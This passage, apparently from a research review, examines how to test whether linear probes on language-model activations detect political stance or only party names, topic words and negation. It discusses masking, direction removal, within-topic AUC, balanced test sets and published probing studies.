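where p_R is the word's share of all words written by Republicans and p_D is its share of all words written by Democrats. A word used equally by both has an f of 0.5. "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music and "Rivian", an electric car brand, in discussions of cars were much more common among Democrats. But many of the words that appeared in GPT-4o's most confident predictions were used about equally by both parties, including "abortion" in health debates and "minimum wage" in economic ones. Masking only words with a lopsided f would leave these in the text.

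This finding counts against the idea that language models infer party purely from word frequencies. If both parties use "abortion" equally often, the word alone can't indicate the writer's party, so the clue must come from the surrounding text. That clue could be the writer's stance on abortion. This would be encouraging for ideology probes, because the model's party predictions would then depend partly on what researchers want to measure.

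The evidence for this is indirect, however, because Lee and colleagues calculated a word's confidence by averaging over all the texts that contained it, and a text that mentions abortion may also contain words that one party favours. They did not mask individual words to see whether the predictions changed. A logistic regression on weighted word counts did almost as well as GPT-4o on single non-political texts from Debate.org, with an F1 of 0.612 against 0.619. Part of the regression's success may have come from recognising frequent posters. When the researchers allowed at most ten texts per user, it scored 0.577 and GPT-4o scored 0.628. Word counts therefore contain some of the signal even in non-political text, but probably not all of it. No one has tested whether a probe on Llama's activations would use the same clues.

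### Masking the training texts or the test texts

Masking only the test texts shows whether an existing probe relied on the masked words. Masking the training texts as well and training a new probe shows how well a probe can predict party without those words. The new probe may score nearly as high as the original by using other clues, even if the original relied heavily on names.

A researcher can also mask only the training texts, so that the probe has no names to learn from, and then use the probe on ordinary text. Names can still affect the probe's output if the language model represents a Republican's name and a typically Republican topic along similar directions, because a probe that learned the topic will then also respond to the name. A name substitution test would detect this.

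If the score drops when researchers mask only the test texts, the probe may have relied on the names, or the placeholders may have disturbed the activations. "PERSON's amnesty bill" is an unusual phrase, and the probe's training data included no activations from text like it. A few odd placeholders could affect the score even at the end of the text. Natural substitutes such as "the politician" should disturb the activations less.

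To separate these explanations, the researcher can mask as many randomly chosen words as there were names, in the same texts and with the same placeholders. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.93 on the original texts, 0.90 with random words masked and 0.80 with names masked. The disturbance to the text would then account for about 0.03 of the drop, and the loss of the names for the other 0.10. The random words should match the names in position and grammatical role, and the researcher should repeat the test with several random selections. The selections should exclude words that express a stance, such as "reject", because masking them could lower the score by removing evidence of the stance itself.

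Researchers could also do the opposite of masking by removing the stance from a probe's test texts and leaving the names and topic words in place. *Polistemics* (2026) includes a similar prompt, which makes a language model rewrite a statement about a party's position to keep the topic and a party placeholder but remove the stance. If the probe still predicted party almost as well on the rewritten texts, it would hardly be using stance. Researchers would need to compare the results with those for rewrites that keep the stance, since rewriting also changes length and style.

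### Removing a direction from the activations

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and remove information about topic or names from the activations. For two topics, the simplest method is to subtract the average activation of the climate texts from the average activation of the border texts, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a topic direction u. The researcher then removes each activation's component along u:

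h′ = h − (u · h)u

For example, if h is (3, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then u · h is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along u. With more topics, the researcher removes several directions. The researcher can then apply the old probe to the new activations to see how much it relied on the removed directions, and train a new probe on them to see how well the remaining information predicts party.

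Removing an estimated topic direction from the activations avoids unfamiliar placeholders and can remove information that the model inferred from context, but it can also remove stance. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, topic (1 for the border, −1 for climate) and stance (1 for conservative, −1 for liberal). Conservatives write 80% of their texts about the border, liberals write 80% of theirs about climate, and each party always takes its usual position. The average border text is then at (1, 0.6) and the average climate text at (−1, −0.6), so the estimated topic direction points partly along stance, and removing it removes some of the stance too.

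Removing that direction shrinks the gap between the average Republican and the average Democratic text from 2 on the stance coordinate to about 1.1 on the one direction that remains. The new probe's score also still depends on topic. It is four times as high for a conservative text on climate as for an equally conservative text on the border.

Researchers can solve this by estimating the topic direction from texts in which both stances are equally common on each topic. In the example, the averages would then be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and removing the difference between them would leave stance intact. For names, researchers can average the differences in activations between the paired texts from a name substitution test.

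Even carefully balanced texts can't separate two properties that the language model represents along the same direction. If party and stance are partly fused, as Zhang's work on images suggests, removing the party-name direction will also remove some of the stance signal. A lower score from the new probe would then not prove that the original probe detected only names.

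## Can a probe separate opposite stances on the same topic?

Masking names or topic words can also remove stance. Researchers can avoid this by using a same-topic opposite-stance test set, in which half of the texts on each issue take the usual left-wing position and half take the usual right-wing one. A word like "border" is then about equally common on both sides, so it doesn't help a probe tell them apart. This is the most direct test of whether a probe detects stance, because the two halves differ in stance and, ideally, in little else.

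### Scoring within topics

Within-topic AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random right-leaning text above a random left-leaning text on the same issue. Researchers calculate it separately for each issue and then average the results. Pairwise accuracy is the share of matched pairs, such as two answers to the same question, in which the right-leaning text scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

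Suppose a probe scores two matched pairs on gun control. In one pair, the left-leaning text gets 0.1 and the right-leaning text 0.3. In the other, they get 0.5 and 0.7. Pairwise accuracy is 100%, but the within-topic AUC is 0.75, because the right-leaning text at 0.3 scores below the left-leaning text at 0.5. Comparing texts within a pair cancels out whatever they share, such as the event they discuss. A monitor usually has to score a single text without a counterpart, so within-topic AUC is closer to practical use.

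Pooling the topics can make a probe look much better at separating stances than it is. In the invented set of climate and border texts, the topic-only probe scores the Republican text higher in 64% of Republican-Democratic pairs (0.8 × 0.8), scores it lower in 4%, and gives equal scores in 32%. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Within each topic, every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.5.

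Pooling issues can also hide a probe's ability to detect stance, even when both stances are equally common on every issue. For example, a probe might score left-leaning and right-leaning texts 0.6 and 0.8 on the border, and −0.8 and −0.6 on climate. Its within-topic AUC is 1, but its pooled AUC is 0.75 because a right-leaning climate text scores below a left-leaning border text. With a cut-off at zero, the probe would label every border text right-leaning and be correct half the time. A high within-topic AUC therefore doesn't make scores comparable across issues, so researchers should also publish the average score for each issue.

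Testing a probe on a single issue takes a fair number of texts, because a probe that guesses at random on 50 pairs will get between about 36% and 64% right in 95% of tests.

### Choosing issues and wording

Each issue needs a recognisable left-wing and right-wing position. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a filter that could help select such issues. It keeps a topic only if people hold strong opposing views on it and the disagreement follows the left-right divide in American or Western politics. This excludes technical debates and regional conflicts with no clear American left and right. The filter also produces a short summary of what each side typically believes about each topic it keeps.

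Opposing sides can use different words even when they discuss the same topic. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) classifies "stricter gun control" as left-wing wording and "protecting gun rights" as right-wing wording. A probe could learn such phrases without detecting whether a text supports or opposes anything. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) looked for neutrally worded opposites, such as "privatization" and "public ownership", because words like "restricted" already have a positive or negative tone. Those two terms still identify the side that uses them, but a test can put both into every sentence. "The city should choose privatization over public ownership" and "The city should choose public ownership over privatization" contain the same words, so a word-count model must score them equally.

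The two sides' texts should also match in length, format and the people they name. For example, numbered lists raised the score of Tam's probe regardless of their subject. The simplest approach is to start with statements that name nobody and add names later as a separate test.

People who haven't seen the intended labels then need to verify the positions. As with the steered essays, they should judge only whether a text supports or opposes a named measure. The researchers can record separately which side usually supports each measure, so people don't need to judge ideology. Such judgements can depend on tone. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) examined news articles rated by people and by language models, and found that sentiment towards the topic affected perceived ideology on nine of 20 topics under at least one of four annotation methods.

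*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) includes a rubric for comparing steered outputs. Under this rubric, emotional tone, party names and political keywords alone do not establish a stronger leaning, and judges should not infer a direction from the topic. The same rules would suit raters working on a test set for probes.

### "Ban abortion" and "ban assault weapons"

Opposite stances often differ in negation or tone, which a probe could mistake for ideology. Four short sentences illustrate the problem.

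| Sentence | Usual leaning in the United States |
|---|---|
| Congress should ban abortion. | Right |
| Congress should not ban abortion. | Left |
| Congress should ban assault weapons. | Left |
| Congress should not ban assault weapons. | Right |

A probe that scores "not" as conservative orders the weapons pair correctly and the abortion pair wrongly. If the test set contained only measures the left supports, such as gun control, a higher minimum wage and limits on emissions, this probe would get every pair right. The test set should therefore be split evenly between measures the left supports and measures it opposes. *Political Plasticity* (2026), a study of prompted models, similarly balances questions the left would answer yes to with questions the right would answer yes to.

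Positive or negative language alone doesn't show a speaker's stance either. In *Get out the vote*, Thomas, Pang and Lee (2006) describe a hypothetical speech that only praises the American flag. Such a speech supports a bill that would ban flag burning, but it may oppose a bill that would lift an existing ban.

The balanced design is especially informative for linear probes. If the activation stored only the topic and the presence of "not", along separate directions, adding "not" would change the score by the same amount in both pairs, so a linear probe would get one pair right and the other wrong. It can get both right only if the language model has already combined the topic and the position into a feature. A small neural network could combine them itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about the language model.

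Researchers should also test the probe on issues that are left out of its training data entirely. Otherwise, the probe can learn the phrases each side uses on each issue. Text classifiers often did much worse on topics or sources missing from their training data. For a probe trained on tweets, researchers would remove every tweet about the test issues before training.

### Debates on the same bill

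In congressional debates, speakers take opposite stances on the same subject. Thomas and colleagues collected 53 debates from the House of Representatives in 2005, with 3,857 uninterrupted stretches of speech. They chose bills on which the losing side gave at least 20% of the speeches, and labelled each speech by whether its speaker voted for or against the bill. They removed speeches containing the word "amendment" because these often addressed a proposed change instead of the bill. They kept each debate whole when splitting the data, with 38 debates for training, 10 for testing and 5 for tuning.

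A support-vector machine based on single words identified the speaker's vote 66.05% of the time. Always choosing the more common vote would have scored 58.37%, and comparing counts of words beginning with "support" and "oppos" scored 62.67%. Word choice therefore revealed only a little about a speaker's position on an unfamiliar bill. A probe on a modern language model might do much better, since it could use the meaning of the whole speech.

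The votes in these debates are for or against a bill, so a researcher would first have to decide which vote was conservative on each bill. Thomas and colleagues note that most votes fell almost completely along party lines. A probe that recognised the speaker's party could therefore predict the conservative vote without detecting any stance. Holding out debates doesn't prevent this, because the same members speak in many of them. With an average of 32.1 speakers in each of 53 debates, there are about 1,700 appearances, or roughly four for each member of the House.

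Speeches by members who voted against their party would separate party from stance, but they are scarce because members usually vote with their party. The vote is also an imperfect label for the speech. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that grandstanding, private deals and changes of mind can make what a member says differ from what the member believes.

### News reports of the same event

News articles offer many more comparisons. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, gathered 3.7 million political articles from 11 American outlets and grouped a balanced selection of them into about 1.06 million clusters, each meant to cover one story. They matched articles published within three days of each other by comparing their vocabulary and the people, places and organisations they named. On a smaller set aligned by hand, the method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.612 (1 would mean it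 always ranked a correct match first), so some clusters must mix different stories.

The labels come from the outlet, so a probe could pick up house style instead of stance, and two articles with opposite labels may not take opposite positions. In one cluster about Donald Trump's positive COVID-19 test, the left-leaning Daily Kos accuses him of lying and "disregarding science". The excerpts from the right-leaning Washington Times and Breitbart mostly report his thanks to the public and his remark that he is doing well. The outlets clearly chose different material, but the right-leaning excerpts don't argue against the Daily Kos article's position.

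Liu and colleagues trained their model to place articles about the same story closer together if their outlets had the same leaning. To discourage it from relying on house style, they added a second objective that pushed apart articles by the same outlet about different stories. They then adapted the model to various classification tasks. Without the second objective, average F1 (out of 100) fell by 2.66 points on stance detection but rose by 0.19 on ideology prediction.

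Another version, which learned to predict each article's left or right label directly, gained 0.72 points on ideology prediction and lost 1.38 on stance detection. These differences are small and come from text classifiers, but they illustrate that a model can get better at predicting partisan labels while getting worse at detecting stance. A stance test built from news clusters would need people to select the articles that actually disagree.

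### Written and generated positions

Generated statements give a researcher the most control, because a language model can write both sides of any issue at the same length without naming a politician. The statements also have no real author or outlet for a probe to detect. But the model writing them may give each side a stereotyped vocabulary and tone, which would make the two sides easier to separate than in real disagreements.

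Two existing collections could supply pairs. Zhang and colleagues used one to find political neurons, and it contains about 6,000 instructions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning response. The other, from Kozlowski and colleagues' persona experiment, has 360 controversial statements on 12 topics and 300 first-person actions on 30 topics, all in opposing pairs. GPT-5-mini supplied the expected leaning of each statement. Kozlowski and colleagues treat these labels as hypotheses, so people would have to check them before using the statements.

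Voting-advice questionnaires combine some of the advantages of real and generated text because they record real disagreements on fixed questions. Parties answer the same policy statements and often add a short explanation. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) trains probes on such statements, answers and comments in English, German and Dutch. One version of its prompt removes the explicit party label by attributing the answer to "an anonymous party", though a comment may still contain the party's slogans or mention its record in government. The model must then choose from a list of parties, so these probes are designed to detect party alignment.

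### Essays that argue both sides

Kim and colleagues come close to a same-topic comparison. They had Mistral write one essay on immigration and one on abortion, then applied one of their name-trained probes to every token. Each essay presents arguments from both sides, so the position changes while the topic and the writer stay the same.

The probe gave liberal readings where the model wrote that supporters of immigration see "many benefits" and that a woman has the right to decide about her own body. It gave conservative readings where the model wrote that immigration can cause problems and that abortion ends a human life. A probe that responded only to the word "immigration" or "abortion" would have given similar readings for both stances. Kim and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and leave a systematic evaluation to later work.

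Tone could explain these examples as well as stance does. In both essays, the liberal passage mentions benefits or rights, while the conservative passage mentions harms or prohibition. The liberal side also comes first each time, so the probe's reading could depend partly on position in the essay. An essay on gun rights, where the conservative side would be defending a right, would help separate tone from ideology. Asking for each essay with the arguments in both orders would control for position.

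The probe's average level is harder to interpret than its movement within an essay. Kim and colleagues say their probe readings across many policy issues may indicate a conservative skew in Mistral. Yet when they had GPT-4o rate unsteered statements from the same model, the average rating was on the liberal side. The two measurements used different prompts, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Within-topic AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

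A researcher could turn the illustration into a test by having people mark which passages support each side, averaging the probe's scores over each passage, and calculating pairwise accuracy across a few hundred essays. The researcher should also score each passage in isolation, because a token's activation in the second half of an essay reflects the first half, including the phrase "on the other hand", which signals a change of side.

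### Opposite statements about 970 headlines

The closest published test on activations is by Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. They object to the single left-right axis that Kim and colleagues used, because people and parties can be on the left in some respects and on the right in others. Their example is France's National Front, which is often described as far right but has supported left-leaning economic policies. They instead divide politics into four dimensions, each with a left and a right pole.

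| Dimension | Left pole | Right pole | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

The researchers took 970 headlines on 17 topics from AllSides and had GPT-4o write about 10,000 left-leaning and right-leaning statements about them. Because the opposing statements about each headline share a topic, a probe that detected only the topic should score about 50%. The researchers trained separate linear probes for each of the four dimensions in eight open models. The best layer's accuracy, averaged over the four dimensions, ranged from 92% in Gemma-1B to 96% in Llama3-8B.

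This is good evidence that activations can separate opposite statements on the same subject, but weaker evidence that the probes detected stance, because GPT-4o received different concept terms for each side. The left-leaning economic terms include "progressive tax" and "wealth redistribution", and the right-leaning ones include "flat tax" and "deregulation". In a published example about rising share prices, the right-leaning statement recommends "a flat tax". Each side had only 10 to 16 terms per dimension, so the same terms probably occur in both the training and test statements. Hu and colleagues don't report a word-count baseline or a test on topics missing from the training data.

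The concept terms may also have produced some doubtful labels. "Regulation" is listed as both a left-leaning economic term and a right-leaning civil term. But on gun policy, one of the civil topics, regulation is a left-wing position in the United States. This could help explain why the probes were least accurate on the civil dimension in all eight models, with scores between 0.85 and 0.92.

Hu and colleagues also tested the probes on statements based on the questionnaire from 8values, a political quiz, and on material from AllSides. In Llama3-8B, the four specialised probes remained highly accurate, while a probe trained on a single left-right axis got worse. They conclude that separate dimensions generalise better. But 8values had also supplied the concepts for the training statements, so the new texts were not fully independent. One new left-leaning example recommends "progressive wealth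 taxes and targeted redistribution", which closely resembles two of the original terms.

For their main argument about the single axis, Hu and colleagues compared directions from different dimensions. Each was the direction along which the differences between left and right statements varied most. The directions for economic equality (a left pole) and civil authority (a right pole) had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 of Llama3-8B and −0.17 at layer 28. They interpret the early similarity as confusion between left and right that later layers resolve. It could also have a non-political source, such as length or style, which might be the main source of variation in the early layers because left and right statements hardly separate there.

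Even if the early correlations have another cause, their argument matters for same-topic tests because an average score can hide differences between areas. A probe that averages 0.7 might reach 0.9 on cultural issues and only 0.5 on economic ones. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) takes a first look at individual areas in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In its plots of the activations for globalisation and the economy, left, centre and right texts fall roughly in order along the main direction. But each area covers many issues, so the plots can't show whether opposite stances on a single issue are in the right order.

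No one appears to have published within-topic AUC for an ideology probe on verified, human-written texts from issues missing from its training data.

### A full evaluation of an invented probe

A complete evaluation would vary both the stance and the party name. Suppose a probe trained on partisan tweets has an AUC of 0.93 on a random test set. A researcher then tests it on 20 issues absent from its training data. The left supports a measure on ten of these issues and opposes one on the other ten. Each statement appears in three versions, attributed to a senator from the party that usually takes that position, to "a senator", and to a senator from the other party.

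The invented probe's score contains a gap of 0.6 between conservative and liberal stances, a gap of 1.2 between Republican and Democratic names, and a gap of 0.4 between texts that oppose a measure and texts that support it. It also contains bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. If Δ is the total gap between right-leaning and left-leaning texts on an issue, then

within-topic AUC = Φ(Δ / √2)

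where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. When the left supports a measure and the usual party is named, all three gaps point the same way, so Δ is 2.2 and the AUC is 0.94. The table gives this probe's results beside those of four noiseless probes that each detect only one thing.

| Party named, and left's view of the measure | Invented probe | Stance only | Topic only | Party name only | Opposition only |
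|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual party, left supports | 0.94 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Usual party, left opposes | 0.84 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| No party, left supports | 0.76 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No party, left opposes | 0.56 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other party, left supports | 0.44 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Other party, left opposes | 0.24 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The invented probe scores very well in the top row, which most resembles natural data, but its average AUC falls from 0.89 with the usual party named to 0.66 with no party named and 0.34 with the other party named. An AUC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to follow the name when name and stance conflict, as in the earlier two-by-two example. The average of 0.66 without party names still shows that the probe is somewhat sensitive to stance, since topic, names and opposition can't raise it.

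Without party names, the probe's score drops from 0.76 when the left supports a measure to 0.56 when the left opposes it. Testing only measures the left supports would therefore have overestimated the probe's ability to detect stance. If the score had been below 0.5 on measures the left opposes, the probe would mostly be detecting negation or disapproval.

If the probe scored 0.93 on the random test set but near 0.5 in every row here, that would suggest it relied on topic. It could also mean that the test statements were too different from tweets for the probe to work. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher can train a new probe on statements from half of the issues and test it on the other half. If the new probe succeeds, the activations contain a usable stance signal that the original probe missed. If it fails too, the model may not represent stance in a linear form that carries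 over between issues, or the test statements may be faulty.

High scores in all six rows would be strong evidence that the probe detects stance, if a word-count model trained on the same data stays near 0.5 on the versions without party names. If the word-count model also does well, slogans or tone probably differ between the sides, and the statements need rewriting. A probe that does well on issues from its training data but poorly on new ones may have learned each side's phrases, or a separate signal for each issue. Such a probe would be unreliable on other issues, but it could still be used to monitor the issues it was trained on once the researcher had ruled out phrases as the explanation.
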